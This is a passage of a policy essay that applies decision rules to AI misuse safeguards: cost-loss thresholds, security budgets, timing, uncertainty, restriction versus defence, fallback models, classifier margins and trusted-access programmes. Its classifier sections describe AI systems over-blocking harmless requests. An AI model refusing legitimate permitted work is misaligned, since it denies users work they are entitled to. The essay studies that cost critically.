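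Most misuse safeguards prevent only part of the loss. With the same symbols as in the four-outcome table, the two expected costs are:

cost of preparing = *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

cost of not preparing = *pL*

Preparing is cheaper when *C* is less than *peL*, so a safeguard is worth having when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*eL*). This threshold is the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it can prevent. In the earlier invented example, a safeguard costing 10 prevented 60% of a loss of 200, so the threshold is 10 ÷ 120, or about 8%.

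Thresholds for real decisions are often low. Richardson lists studies that put them at 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for protecting orchards, 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads.

A planner with a low threshold should expect to be over-prepared most of the time. If a council grits its roads on nights when the chance of ice is 15%, the grit will be unnecessary on about 17 nights out of 20, but the council will still save money over the years. A safeguard that turns out to have been unnecessary is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision.

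Planners need probabilities to use the rule, and a yes/no forecast can be useless to them. In Richardson's data, one yes/no rain forecast gave users with thresholds near 30% up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but gave no benefit to users with thresholds below 20% or above 60%. Probability forecasts helped every user more, because each could act at their own threshold. Thompson estimated in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (1972) that better forecasting could save the US economy $739 million a year, and that $322 million of this could come from better use of the uncertainty in existing forecasts, without new science.

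AI developers mostly publish yes/no forecasts about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A hospital deciding whether to bring forward an expensive software upgrade would learn more from a probability.

By this rule, a capability threshold makes economic sense if it marks the level of ability at which *p* reaches *C* ÷ (*eL*). Cheap, effective safeguards should therefore start at a lower level of ability than costly or less effective ones, so a single trigger for a whole package of safeguards will be too late for some and too early for others. Anterola and colleagues propose deriving thresholds from expected harm, which covers *p* and *L* but leaves out the safeguard's cost. They note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). These definitions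 don't specify how probable such a loss must be before a given safeguard is worth its cost.

### Three invented cases

All the figures in these cases are invented, and they describe one possible safeguard in each domain, not the domain as a whole.

| | Cost *C* | Loss *L* | Share prevented *e* | Preventable loss *eL* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | 10 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 6.25% |
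| **Cyber** | 40 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 40% |
| **Persuasion** | 10 | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 111% |

The biology safeguard is worth having even if the threat probably won't arrive. At a probability of 10%, the expected cost is 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 14 with the safeguard and 20 without it.

The cyber safeguard protects against an equally large loss, but it costs four times as much and prevents less of the damage, so its threshold is more than six times as high.

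The persuasion safeguard is never worth buying, because its threshold is above 100%. Even if the threat were certain, the planner would pay 10 for the safeguard and lose another 21, a total of 31, compared with 30 for doing nothing. A planner who left out effectiveness and divided *C* by *L* would get a threshold of 33% and might well buy it.

Halving the safeguard's effectiveness, *e*, doubles the threshold, and so does halving the stakes, *L*. Public argument about AI misuse is mostly about *L* and *p*, though *e* is often the easiest of the three to measure and the only one that a developer can raise through better engineering. Better classifiers can also reduce *C*. If 8 of the biology safeguard's cost of 10 is blocked legitimate work, and an improved classifier removes 85% of that blocking, the cost falls to 3.2 and the threshold to 2%. The 85% is about the reduction in biology fallbacks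 that Anthropic reported for Fable 5 in August.

Other inputs could reverse the order of the three domains:

| Change to one input | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology:** attackers can switch to an open-weight model, so *e* falls from 0.8 to 0.1 | 6.25% | 50% |
| **Cyber:** a cheaper method does the same job, so *C* falls from 40 to 5 | 40% | 5% |
| **Persuasion:** a stolen election is ten times as harmful as assumed, so *L* rises from 30 to 300 | 111% | 11% |

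All of these changes are plausible. Anthropic reduced the computation its classifiers need by more than a factor of ten between versions, and there is no agreed value for the harm done by a stolen election.

The threshold also depends on whose costs and losses the planner counts. If a developer would bear only a tenth of the loss from a biological attack, and the public the rest, the developer's threshold for the biology safeguard is 10 ÷ (0.8 × 20), or 62.5%. The developer could then follow the rule correctly and still leave out a safeguard that the public would want once the probability of an attack passed 6.25%. Governments can correct this by making the developer liable for more of the loss or by requiring the safeguard.

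### How much to spend

The cost-loss rule applies to a safeguard with a fixed price. But many security budgets can be any size, so the planner has to decide how much to spend. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of that choice for information security. They found that a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss from a breach.

The 37% comes from diminishing returns. In one version of the model, each extra unit of money removes about the same percentage of the remaining risk, so early spending achieves much more than later spending. If *k* is that rate and *z* is the amount spent, the remaining expected loss is *pL* × exp(−*kz*). The planner should stop when one more unit of money prevents only one unit of expected loss, which happens at *z* = ln(*kpL*) ÷ *k*. As a share of the original expected loss, *pL*, the best budget is ln(*x*) ÷ *x*, where *x*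 = *kpL*. This share is largest when *x* is about 2.718, where it equals 1 ÷ 2.718, or about 37%.

With an expected loss of 100, three invented safeguards give these results:

| How well the money works | Best budget | Share of loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (*x* = 1.2) | 15 | 17% |
| Moderately (*x* = 2.718) | 37 | 63% |
| Very well (*x* = 20) | 15 | 95% |

A small security budget can therefore be right either because the money works so well that a planner doesn't need much of it, or because it works so poorly that spending more would achieve little.

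The limit depends on the shape of the curve. Critics of the model have found other plausible curves on which a company should spend at least half its expected loss, and some on which it could justify spending nearly all of it. A safeguard that works only when complete is one exception to the limit. In the biology case at a probability of 10%, the safeguard costs 10, which is half the expected loss of 20 and well over the limit, but it is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of 16. A misuse classifier may resemble this case more than the smooth curve, since a half-built classifier gives no protection.

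Gordon and Loeb were also writing about a company that protects its own data. An AI developer that applied their 37% figure to its own expected losses would leave out the harm to everyone else. The figure is a useful check on a budget that seems to grow without a reason, but it is poor grounds for refusing a particular safeguard.

### Choosing a date

This section has so far assumed that the threat either arrives or doesn't. A planner who expects it to arrive eventually also has to decide when to be ready, and should usually be ready before the most likely date. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a traveller with a flight to catch. Leaving extremely early wastes time, but missing check-in is much worse.

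Shopkeepers solve this problem with the newsvendor rule, which *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, traces to an 1888 paper on banking. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and clears leftovers for $40. An unsold ornament therefore costs the shop $15, and a missed sale costs it $25. The shop should keep adding ornaments until the chance of selling the next one drops below 15 ÷ (15 + 25), or 37.5%. It has a 55% chance of selling a seventh ornament and a 25% chance of selling an eighth, so it orders seven.

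For dates, the planner compares being ready in a given month with being ready a month later. The delay saves a month of early costs if the threat hasn't arrived, and adds a month of losses if it has. The planner should be ready on the date when the chance that the threat has already arrived equals:

cost of a month early ÷ (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)

If being ready a month late is nine times as bad as being ready a month early, the planner should be ready by the date that has a 10% chance of being too late, because 1 ÷ (1 + 9) is 10%.

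In an invented example, suppose the threat is equally likely to arrive at any time from month 12 to month 52, and each month of being ready early costs 1 while each month late costs 9. The planner should be ready at month 16, a tenth of the way through that period. The median, the date with an even chance of being too late, is month 32. The table gives the expected costs.

| Ready in month | Expected cost of being early | Expected cost of being late | Total |
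|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 16 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 18.0 |
| 22 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |

Aiming for the median, which is what many people mean by "the forecast", nearly triples the cost. As *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) explains, the median is the right target only when too much and too little are equally costly. Missing the best date by a few months matters much less, since being ready at month 12 or month 20 costs 20 in total, compared with 18 at month 16.

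The planner doesn't need to know exactly how much worse being late is than being early, either. If it is three times as bad, the date is month 22, and if it is 19 times as bad, the date is month 14.

When being late is worse than being early, a wider forecast is a reason to finish preparing sooner, though people often treat uncertainty about timing as a reason to put off a decision. If the threat could arrive at any time from month 2 to month 62, the median is still month 32, but the planner should now be ready by month 8. This matters most in cyber, where progress has outpaced several published trends and a planner has good reason to extend the range earlier.

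The threat may also never arrive. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives at all, and the same range applies if it does, the chance that it has already arrived reaches 10% at month 20. If the chance that it ever arrives is below 10%, the chance that it has already arrived never reaches 10%, and the planner shouldn't build the safeguard. The newsvendor rule is the cost-loss rule applied month by month. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) makes the underlying connection that, when costs rise in proportion to the error, the cost-loss ratio determines which point in the range of forecasts a user should act on.

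Losses don't always build up steadily, and in biology the whole loss may come at once. A planner can still use an average monthly loss in the formula, though almost no month's loss will match it. The formula also gives the date by which a safeguard should be ready. If the safeguard takes ten months to build, a planner aiming for month 16 has to start by month 6.

### When nobody knows the probability

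All of this assumes that the planner has a believable *p*. For biological attacks, the highest estimate of the risk in the middle half of forecasters' estimates is 200 times the lowest.

Disagreement about *p* matters to this decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. In the cyber case, where the threshold is 40%, a planner whose advisers give estimates between 5% and 30% can skip the safeguard without resolving their disagreement.

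Leonard Savage, a statistician, proposed a rule in 1951 called minimax regret, which needs no probabilities. The planner works out the largest regret each choice could lead to and picks the choice with the smallest one. In the cyber case, if the threat arrives, a planner who built the safeguard loses 140 and one who didn't loses 200, so the regret of not building is 60. If the threat doesn't arrive, the regret of building is the 40 it cost.

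| | Regret if the threat arrives | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| **Wait** | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A planner following minimax regret therefore builds. But if *p* is 30%, the expected cost is 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 70 for building and 0.3 × 200 = 60 for waiting, so a planner following the cost-loss rule waits.

The two rules give different answers because minimax regret ignores how probable the threat is. For a single safeguard, the largest regret from building is *C* and the largest regret from waiting is *eL* − *C*. Minimax regret therefore favours building whenever *C* is less than half of *eL*, as the cost-loss rule would if *p* were always 50%. That probability is a reasonable guess for some threats but badly wrong for others. In the biology case, the largest regret is 10 from building and 150 from waiting, so minimax regret favours building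 even if the chance of the threat is one in a thousand. At that probability, the safeguard would cost 10 to prevent an expected loss of 0.16.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the decision under minimax regret. Suppose the company in the cyber case could also drop its existing safeguards, which would save it 50 if the threat doesn't arrive and raise its loss to 300 if it does. The largest regret from dropping them is 160, so the company rejects that option. But the possible saving of 50 raises building's largest regret from 40 to 90, while waiting's stays at 60, so the company now waits instead of building.

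One compromise is to consider only credible probabilities. The planner sets the lowest and highest credible *p*, then compares the worst regret, measured by expected cost, that each choice could bring within that range. With one safeguard to accept or refuse, this means comparing the midpoint of the range with the cost-loss threshold. If the credible range in the cyber case is 10% to 50%, the midpoint is 30%, and the planner waits. In the biology case, the planner builds if the 200-fold range runs from 0.1% to 20% (midpoint about 10%), but not if it runs from 0.05% to 10% (midpoint about 5%).

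When a range is that wide, the lower end hardly affects the midpoint. The dispute is then about how high an estimate the planner should take seriously, which is at least narrower than a dispute over the whole range of expert opinion. Using the midpoint also gives a lot of influence to whoever offers the highest estimate, so the planner needs a standard for accepting estimates, such as requiring a written model that others can check.

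Thompson describes a different kind of caution, for weather users who have limited money and can't survive a run of bad luck. Using a long record of forecasts and outcomes, he calculated how far off the stated probabilities might be and lowered the threshold for acting to allow for it. For rain forecasts a day and a half ahead, a user who would otherwise act at 40% would act at 25%. Thompson called this a "mini-max" tactic, but unlike minimax regret it still depends on the forecast. A planner who made the same adjustment in the cyber case would build at a *p* of 30%. But the size of the adjustment was based on Thompson's record, and no such record exists for AI misuse.

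The reason for that caution carries over better than the number does. The cost-loss rule minimises average cost over many decisions, which is of little use to someone whom a single loss would ruin. Course notes from the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn students that a small chance of catastrophe may not reach the threshold, even if the event would bankrupt the client. A risk-averse planner should therefore act at a lower probability than *C* ÷ (*eL*).

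Richardson explains how to find that lower probability without pricing every outcome, which could help with persuasion risks. An adviser asks an official to choose between paying for a safeguard and accepting some chance of the worst outcome, such as a stolen election. The adviser then varies the chance until the official can't decide. If that point is 6%, the official's threshold is 6% for a safeguard that would remove the danger completely. If the safeguard would remove only 30% of the danger, the threshold rises to about 20% (6% ÷ 0.3). The answer still reflects one official's politics, but it makes the judgement explicit enough for others to challenge.

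### Losses too large to average

A deeper problem arises if the worst outcomes are so bad that the average loss has no stable value. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that this can happen when people don't know the basic structure of the system they are predicting. His main example was climate change, but his argument applies to rare catastrophes in general.

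The argument depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. The table below uses invented numbers. The first row is for a loss of 100 with a probability of 10%, and the loss in each later row is ten times as large as in the row before. The columns show how much each loss adds to the expected total if the probability falls by a factor of 100, 10 or 5 from one row to the next.

| Size of loss | Probability falls 100-fold | Probability falls 10-fold | Probability falls 5-fold |
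|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 80 |
| **Total so far** | 11.11 | 40 | 150 |

When probability falls 100-fold, a planner can ignore the rarest disasters, because further rows add almost nothing to the total. When it falls more slowly, the distribution has what statisticians call a fat tail. Every extra row then adds at least as much as the one before, so the total depends on where the planner stops counting.

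Planners have to estimate how fast the probability falls as losses grow, with very few extreme events to learn from. Weitzman shows that accounting for this uncertainty makes the tail fatter, and that new data doesn't fully remove the effect. If the tail is fat enough, extreme losses dominate the calculation and *p* > *C* ÷ (*eL*) is no longer informative, because *L* could be almost any large number. Biological attacks may well have such a tail, since even Righetti's very wide interval for yearly deaths excludes the worst 5% of outcomes.

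Nordhaus (2010), another economist of climate change, replied that the expected loss is infinite only under limited conditions, when the tail is fat enough and people's aversion to extreme losses is strong enough. The expected loss from an attack must also be finite because no attack can kill more people than exist. But a planner still can't use the figure if it depends heavily on the largest loss allowed and experts have no good way to choose that maximum.

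A better reply for safeguards is that the rule uses *eL*, the loss that the safeguard can prevent, and extreme losses may be the ones it is least able to prevent. Suppose novices and state weapons programmes each cause half of a loss of 200. A classifier prevents 80% of the harm from novices and 5% of the harm from states, so it prevents 85 in total. If the state attacks become ten times as harmful, the total loss rises from 200 to 1,100, but the preventable loss rises only from 85 to 130. If the classifier costs 10, its threshold falls only from 12% to 8%, even though the total loss has risen more than fivefold.

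Weitzman's argument strongly supports measures that would still work in the worst cases, and gives weaker support to others. So a planner who invokes a catastrophe to justify a safeguard should also explain how the safeguard would stop that catastrophe.

### When the precaution is itself a risk

Some people would avoid these calculations by adopting the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes its strongest form, in which people who create a potential risk carry the burden of proof, and regulators must act even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. A developer would then have to prove that a new model is safe before releasing it.

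Sunstein, a legal scholar, rejects this version because precautions carry risks too. If regulators must prevent every possible harm, they must also prevent the harms their own regulations could cause. The principle then forbids regulation, inaction "and everything in between".

In AI misuse, a regulator could often cite precaution both for and against a safeguard. A broad block on biology questions may stop someone from making a weapon, but it may also delay a vaccine. The June export controls shut out both attackers and defenders.

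Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that few people hold its strongest version. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with the cost-loss rule, which doesn't require certainty. The declaration mostly rules out the bad argument that we should wait because nobody has yet proved the danger. Sunstein himself grants in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the principle can draw attention to neglected problems and can resemble a plea for insurance.

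The risks on the two sides may also differ in size. Blocking too many biology questions usually slows work and loses some discoveries, while blocking too few could lead to an epidemic. A principle limited to catastrophic harm would then favour blocking, unless the block itself could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by slowing the response to a natural pandemic. Trusted access for vaccine researchers reduces that danger, so the case for a strict public block is stronger where such a programme works well.

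*The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) proposes balancing costs against benefits instead. That is sound advice when the planner has usable numbers, but it can't settle a case where credible values of *p* lie on both sides of the threshold. In such a case, the burden of proof can determine what happens by default. Developers know more than anyone else about what their safeguards cost and how many attacks they stop, so a regulator could reasonably assume a low *C* and a high *e* until a developer publishes evidence to the contrary. The developer would not have to prove a model harmless, which nobody could do, before releasing it, but it would have a reason to share what it knows.

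Planners can also use cost to choose safeguards when the probability is too uncertain to guide them. In 1989 Granger Morgan, of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a policy of "prudent avoidance" for the electromagnetic fields around power lines, whose danger to health was unknown. Governments would look for ways to reduce exposure and adopt only those that seemed worth the money. In the invented biology case, this policy favours starting with partial measures. One that costs 1 and prevents a fifth of the loss has a threshold of 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%, compared with 6.25% for the full safeguard. A planner who believes *p* is around 4% can buy the partial measure now and leave the rest until the evidence improves.

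## Choosing between restricting access and strengthening defences

Under the cost-loss rule, two safeguards with the same cost and effectiveness are equally good, but they may perform very differently when the forecast is wrong. A block on hacking requests hinders legitimate users every day, and an attacker can get round it by downloading a similar model. Patching software costs money, but it also keeps out criminals who have never used AI. A planner who distrusts the forecast can compare safeguards by the burden each imposes if the threat never comes and the protection it still gives if the threat comes early.

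| Safeguard | If the threat never comes | If the threat comes early |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking requests to a model | Users lose legitimate work and get little in return | Works at once, until attackers can download a similar model |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training data | The model may be worse at useful science | Works only if the developer did it before training |
| Screening orders for DNA | Laboratories face some cost and delay | Works whichever model the attacker used, if the supplier screens |
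| Patching software | Fewer ordinary break-ins | Protects only systems whose owners have installed the patches |
| Disease surveillance and vaccine capacity | Faster response to natural outbreaks | Little help if construction has only just begun |
| Proof of where content came from | Less ordinary forgery | Little help until publishers and audiences use it |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists the weaknesses of many of these measures in biology. Filtering the training data protects a downloaded model for longer than a classifier does, but it can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and the model may still piece together dangerous ideas from harmless material. Deleting knowledge after training is less durable, because a user may be able to restore it with a little further training. DNA suppliers can check orders against databases of dangerous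 sequences, but the databases have gaps. When the Forum wrote, no law required these checks, so some suppliers didn't make them.

An invented example shows how speed and durability interact. Suppose a leading model becomes dangerous today, open-weight models catch up in nine months, and misuse would cost 10 a month for three years. Restricting the leading model costs 2 a month in blocked work and prevents 80% of the harm for the first nine months, then 10%. Strengthening defences costs 60, takes 18 months and then prevents half of the harm. It also saves 50 over the three years by stopping ordinary attacks. The table gives the net gain compared with doing nothing.

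| Choice | Threat never comes | Threat comes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict for nine months | −18 | +54 |
| Restrict for three years | −72 | +27 |
| Strengthen defences | −10 | +80 |
| Strengthen defences and restrict for nine months | −28 | +134 |

Keeping the restriction after open-weight models catch up costs another 54 and prevents only 27 of harm. Even the best choice leaves people unprotected between months nine and 18, when misuse causes 90 of harm. The case for defences also relies on the 50 they save whether or not the threat arrives. Without that saving, defences would lose 60 if the threat never came, compared with 18 for the short restriction.

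### Limiting the spread of dangerous models

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, have argued in a paper for keeping dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the paper an unusually clear statement of that position. Under the paper's plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would stop anyone stealing the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would make those models less useful to attackers.

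Toner, a policy researcher who used to sit on OpenAI's board, accepts most of the reasoning for restricting access, which is that AI could make massive attacks much easier, some people would attempt them, society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. The last point is the best argument for restriction. If defences stop 95% of attacks and there are 20 attempts (both invented figures), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If restricting access cuts the attempts to four, the chance falls to 19%.

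Toner objects that restriction can't last. The best model at any moment costs more to train than the one before, but the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government can find out who is training the most advanced models by watching a few huge computing clusters, but to stop anyone from getting help with smallpox, it would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. If the cost of reaching that level falls by two-thirds a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today could cost $1.2 million in four years and $15,000 in eight. Toner concludes that controls would become more invasive as they became less effective.

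Toner would instead prepare during the delay before a dangerous ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". In cyber, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, and developers could build new abilities into defensive software before attackers have them. In biology, governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and pay for vaccines that work against many strains. Toner supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders learn sooner what is coming.

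The disagreement is partly about how long restriction should last. Toner finds that many people who say they want nonproliferation would settle for delaying open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view. She also admits that her plan could fail if several threats arrive together, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

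Estimates of the buffer vary. Toner says an ability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the historical lag of the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, at six months to a year, and notes that the newest ones are competitive on some tasks. These figures measure different delays. A lone attacker may have to wait until a model runs on a laptop, but a criminal gang can rent better hardware and use an open-weight model as soon as it comes out. A planner worried about gangs or states should therefore assume the shorter buffer.

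### Giving defenders wide access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks restricting access to AI makes people less safe, at least in cyber. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so Saxe expects defenders to gain more from AI. Saxe would let everyone use the full cyber abilities of hosted models, while developers monitor for abuse and respond quickly, and wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, mainly because the alternative is to let Chinese models run commands on important servers.

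Some of this is persuasive. If open-weight models are only a few months behind, as Saxe believes, a long restriction hinders defenders far more than attackers. But Saxe also expects attackers to avoid hosted models because developers can monitor their use. The criminals and suspected state hackers in Anthropic's later misuse report used Claude, a hosted model, and monitoring caught some of them only after they had stolen data. Saxe's point about skilled attackers also doesn't apply to unskilled ones, who may gain the most.

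The argument depends most on whether defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Rescorla agrees that restrictions can't stop sophisticated users, who can turn to open models, but thinks AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, a programme to help defenders, it conceded that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company now offers open-source projects free security scans and sends engineers to help protect critical infrastructure. Such help matters because finding a flaw protects nobody until a maintainer writes a patch and users install it.

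OpenAI's position lies between opening access to everyone and limiting it to a short list of approved companies. Its action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), aims to get AI to more defenders. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's main mechanism is a tiered programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it planned to extend to all levels of government, companies that protect many users, and smaller providers of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) calls for broad access that "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

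Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that one reason to hurry is that malicious groups can do real harm with mid-tier models. If she is right, restricting access to the best models leaves much of the danger in place.

Small hospitals and water companies may also lack the money and staff to use a model they are allowed to have. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Part of that is a discount on its own products, so the programme may cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion. The training and support may help a water company more than the discount.

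### Where each argument holds

None of these arguments is equally strong in all three domains.

| | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrict indefinitely** | Weak: attackers have alternatives, and defenders lose tools | Stronger: even one success could be catastrophic | Weak: existing models can already persuade |
| **Restrict briefly and build defences** | Strong if owners install patches in time | Good, but defences may take longer than the buffer | Incomplete: few defences are ready to build |
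| **Open access with monitoring** | Plausible, if defenders act faster than attackers | Weak: nobody can patch people quickly | Little help: monitoring rarely reveals who is behind a message |

Saxe writes only about cyber, and the argument shouldn't be extended to biology. A software company can use a model to find a flaw, write a patch and send it to millions of computers. A vaccine maker could use the same model to design a vaccine but would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to people. Defenders in biology would therefore gain less from equal access, and a mistake could do far more harm. A developer that released the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities also couldn't take them back.

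Toner's plan suits biology better, but the buffer may be too short for some defences. A health ministry can stockpile masks within a year, while a vaccine that works against every strain of flu could take much longer. A short restriction therefore helps most if the government spends the time on measures it can finish. It should still start the slower ones, since it will also need them for the next dangerous ability.

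In persuasion, the experiments on political conversations suggest that restricting the largest models would achieve little, because training for persuasion mattered more than size. An operative could train an open-weight model instead. Toner gives no examples of defences against persuasion, but Rescorla suggests better ways of proving where legitimate content came from, since software can't reliably detect much AI-generated material. For instance, a broadcaster could digitally sign each video, and a viewer's phone could use the signature to check that the video came from the broadcaster and hasn't been altered.

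Such signatures would help against a fake recording of a candidate, but they wouldn't stop hundreds of false personas from arguing with voters, because a persona doesn't claim to be a broadcaster. Watermarks in AI text could expose some of these personas. Under a European code of practice, Anthropic adds an invisible watermark to text from Claude models released since 2 August 2026, and lets eligible researchers, regulators and fact-checkers test for it. But an operative can use a model without a watermark. Neither measure works unless many companies adopt it.

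### Sending requests to a weaker model

Developers can also design restrictions so that mistakes do less harm. A fallback limits the harm from a false positive to the gap in performance between two models, and Anthropic has published scores that give a rough idea of the size of that gap.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks | 52.6% | 29.0% |
| Operating a computer, strict scoring | 41.7% | 39.6% |

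A user who switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 loses nearly half of the successes on research tasks but hardly any on ordinary computer tasks. The real gaps may be larger, because Anthropic left Fable's safeguards on during testing. An Opus model may have handled some of Fable's research tasks, and any computer task that triggered a safeguard scored zero.

Falling back to a weaker model for risky requests is safe only if that model can't do the dangerous task. When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it received, according to Axios. By August, Anthropic was sending biology requests to Opus 5. Upgrading the fallback gives legitimate users better answers, but the fallback may eventually be capable enough to need restricting too, so the developer has to test both models.

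### Widening and narrowing the safety margin

A safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks in case some are dangerous. In explaining the August biology update, Anthropic sorts requests into clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign and clearly benign. It means to block the first two kinds. Its safety margin is the very likely benign requests it also blocks, and it narrowed that margin in August.

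A classifier typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold at which blocking starts. Lowering the threshold widens the margin. The table shows the effect with invented figures for a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones.

| Block at a score of | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Extra harmless blocks per extra harmful block |
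|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (narrow margin) | 5,000 | 70 | |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 95 | 1,800 |
| 0.2 (wide margin) | 300,000 | 99 | 62,500 |

Catching the last few harmful requests produces by far the most false positives per request caught. A wide margin makes sense only if each of those requests could do enormous damage or each false positive does users very little harm. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them reduces that harm. If the weaker model's answer is worth 90% as much to a user as the stronger model's, diverting 62,500 requests loses users only as much value as refusing 6,250.

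A margin is attractive mainly because the developer can move it without retraining the classifier. The developer could lower the cut-off on the day someone reports a jailbreak and raise it again once staff have fixed the problem. But changing the cut-off doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's August update did improve the classifier in this way, but it took several weeks.

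The right safety margin also depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards because the model was more capable. Those safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, even after the improvements since Fable 5. As long as models keep improving, safeguards may not loosen much for users even when the classifiers get better.

### Who gets trusted access

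Some requests look the same whether a scientist or an attacker sends them. A company making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. No classifier can distinguish such scientists from attackers by the request alone, but trusted access adds information about who is asking.

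Anthropic's general models, including Fable 5.1, "block most cyber work" (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Security professionals who need more access can apply for one of three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity checks and security requirements, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. OpenAI runs similar schemes in both fields.

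| Programme | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations doing defensive work such as incident response | Anthropic keeps their data; logins that resist phishing and no API keys by 15 December 2026 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission | Stricter checks; Anthropic keeps their data |
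| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Applicants who need the fewest cyber blocks | The strictest checks; Anthropic keeps their data |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Looser biology safeguards only; all others stay on |
| OpenAI, biology | People who can show their identity, their institution and their authority to apply for it | A research purpose that fits the institution's mission; more documents if OpenAI asks |
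| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Security companies and researchers | OpenAI must vet them first |

The last row comes from Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), and the biology conditions from OpenAI's application rules.

Some of these conditions will be awkward for honest applicants. An API key lets a program use the model directly, so a team that has built one into its tools will have to change how it logs in. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists accepting closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. That surveillance may be hard to accept for a consultant whose clients forbid sharing data about their weaknesses.

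The Frontier Model Forum warns that applicants can pass identity checks with stolen identities, and that the checks shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous. The checks should work well against a beginner with no institutional affiliation, but less well against trained, state-linked scientists like those in Anthropic's misuse report. A developer therefore still needs to monitor verified users.

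Biologists waited a long time for access. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June but did not announce that it had enrolled the first participants in the life-sciences programme until 27 August, 11 weeks later. That day, it also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists in research groups whose leader worked at an academic or non-profit institution, but biologists and chemists could use them only with Opus models. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a vaccine laboratory in Europe could not use it, whatever its credentials.

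Access has widened since then. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest version as available to vetted organisations through both programmes. But on the sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, Anthropic says only that it will notify applicants if their organisation may be eligible, and gives no date. Without one, a laboratory can't easily plan a six-month project around the model.

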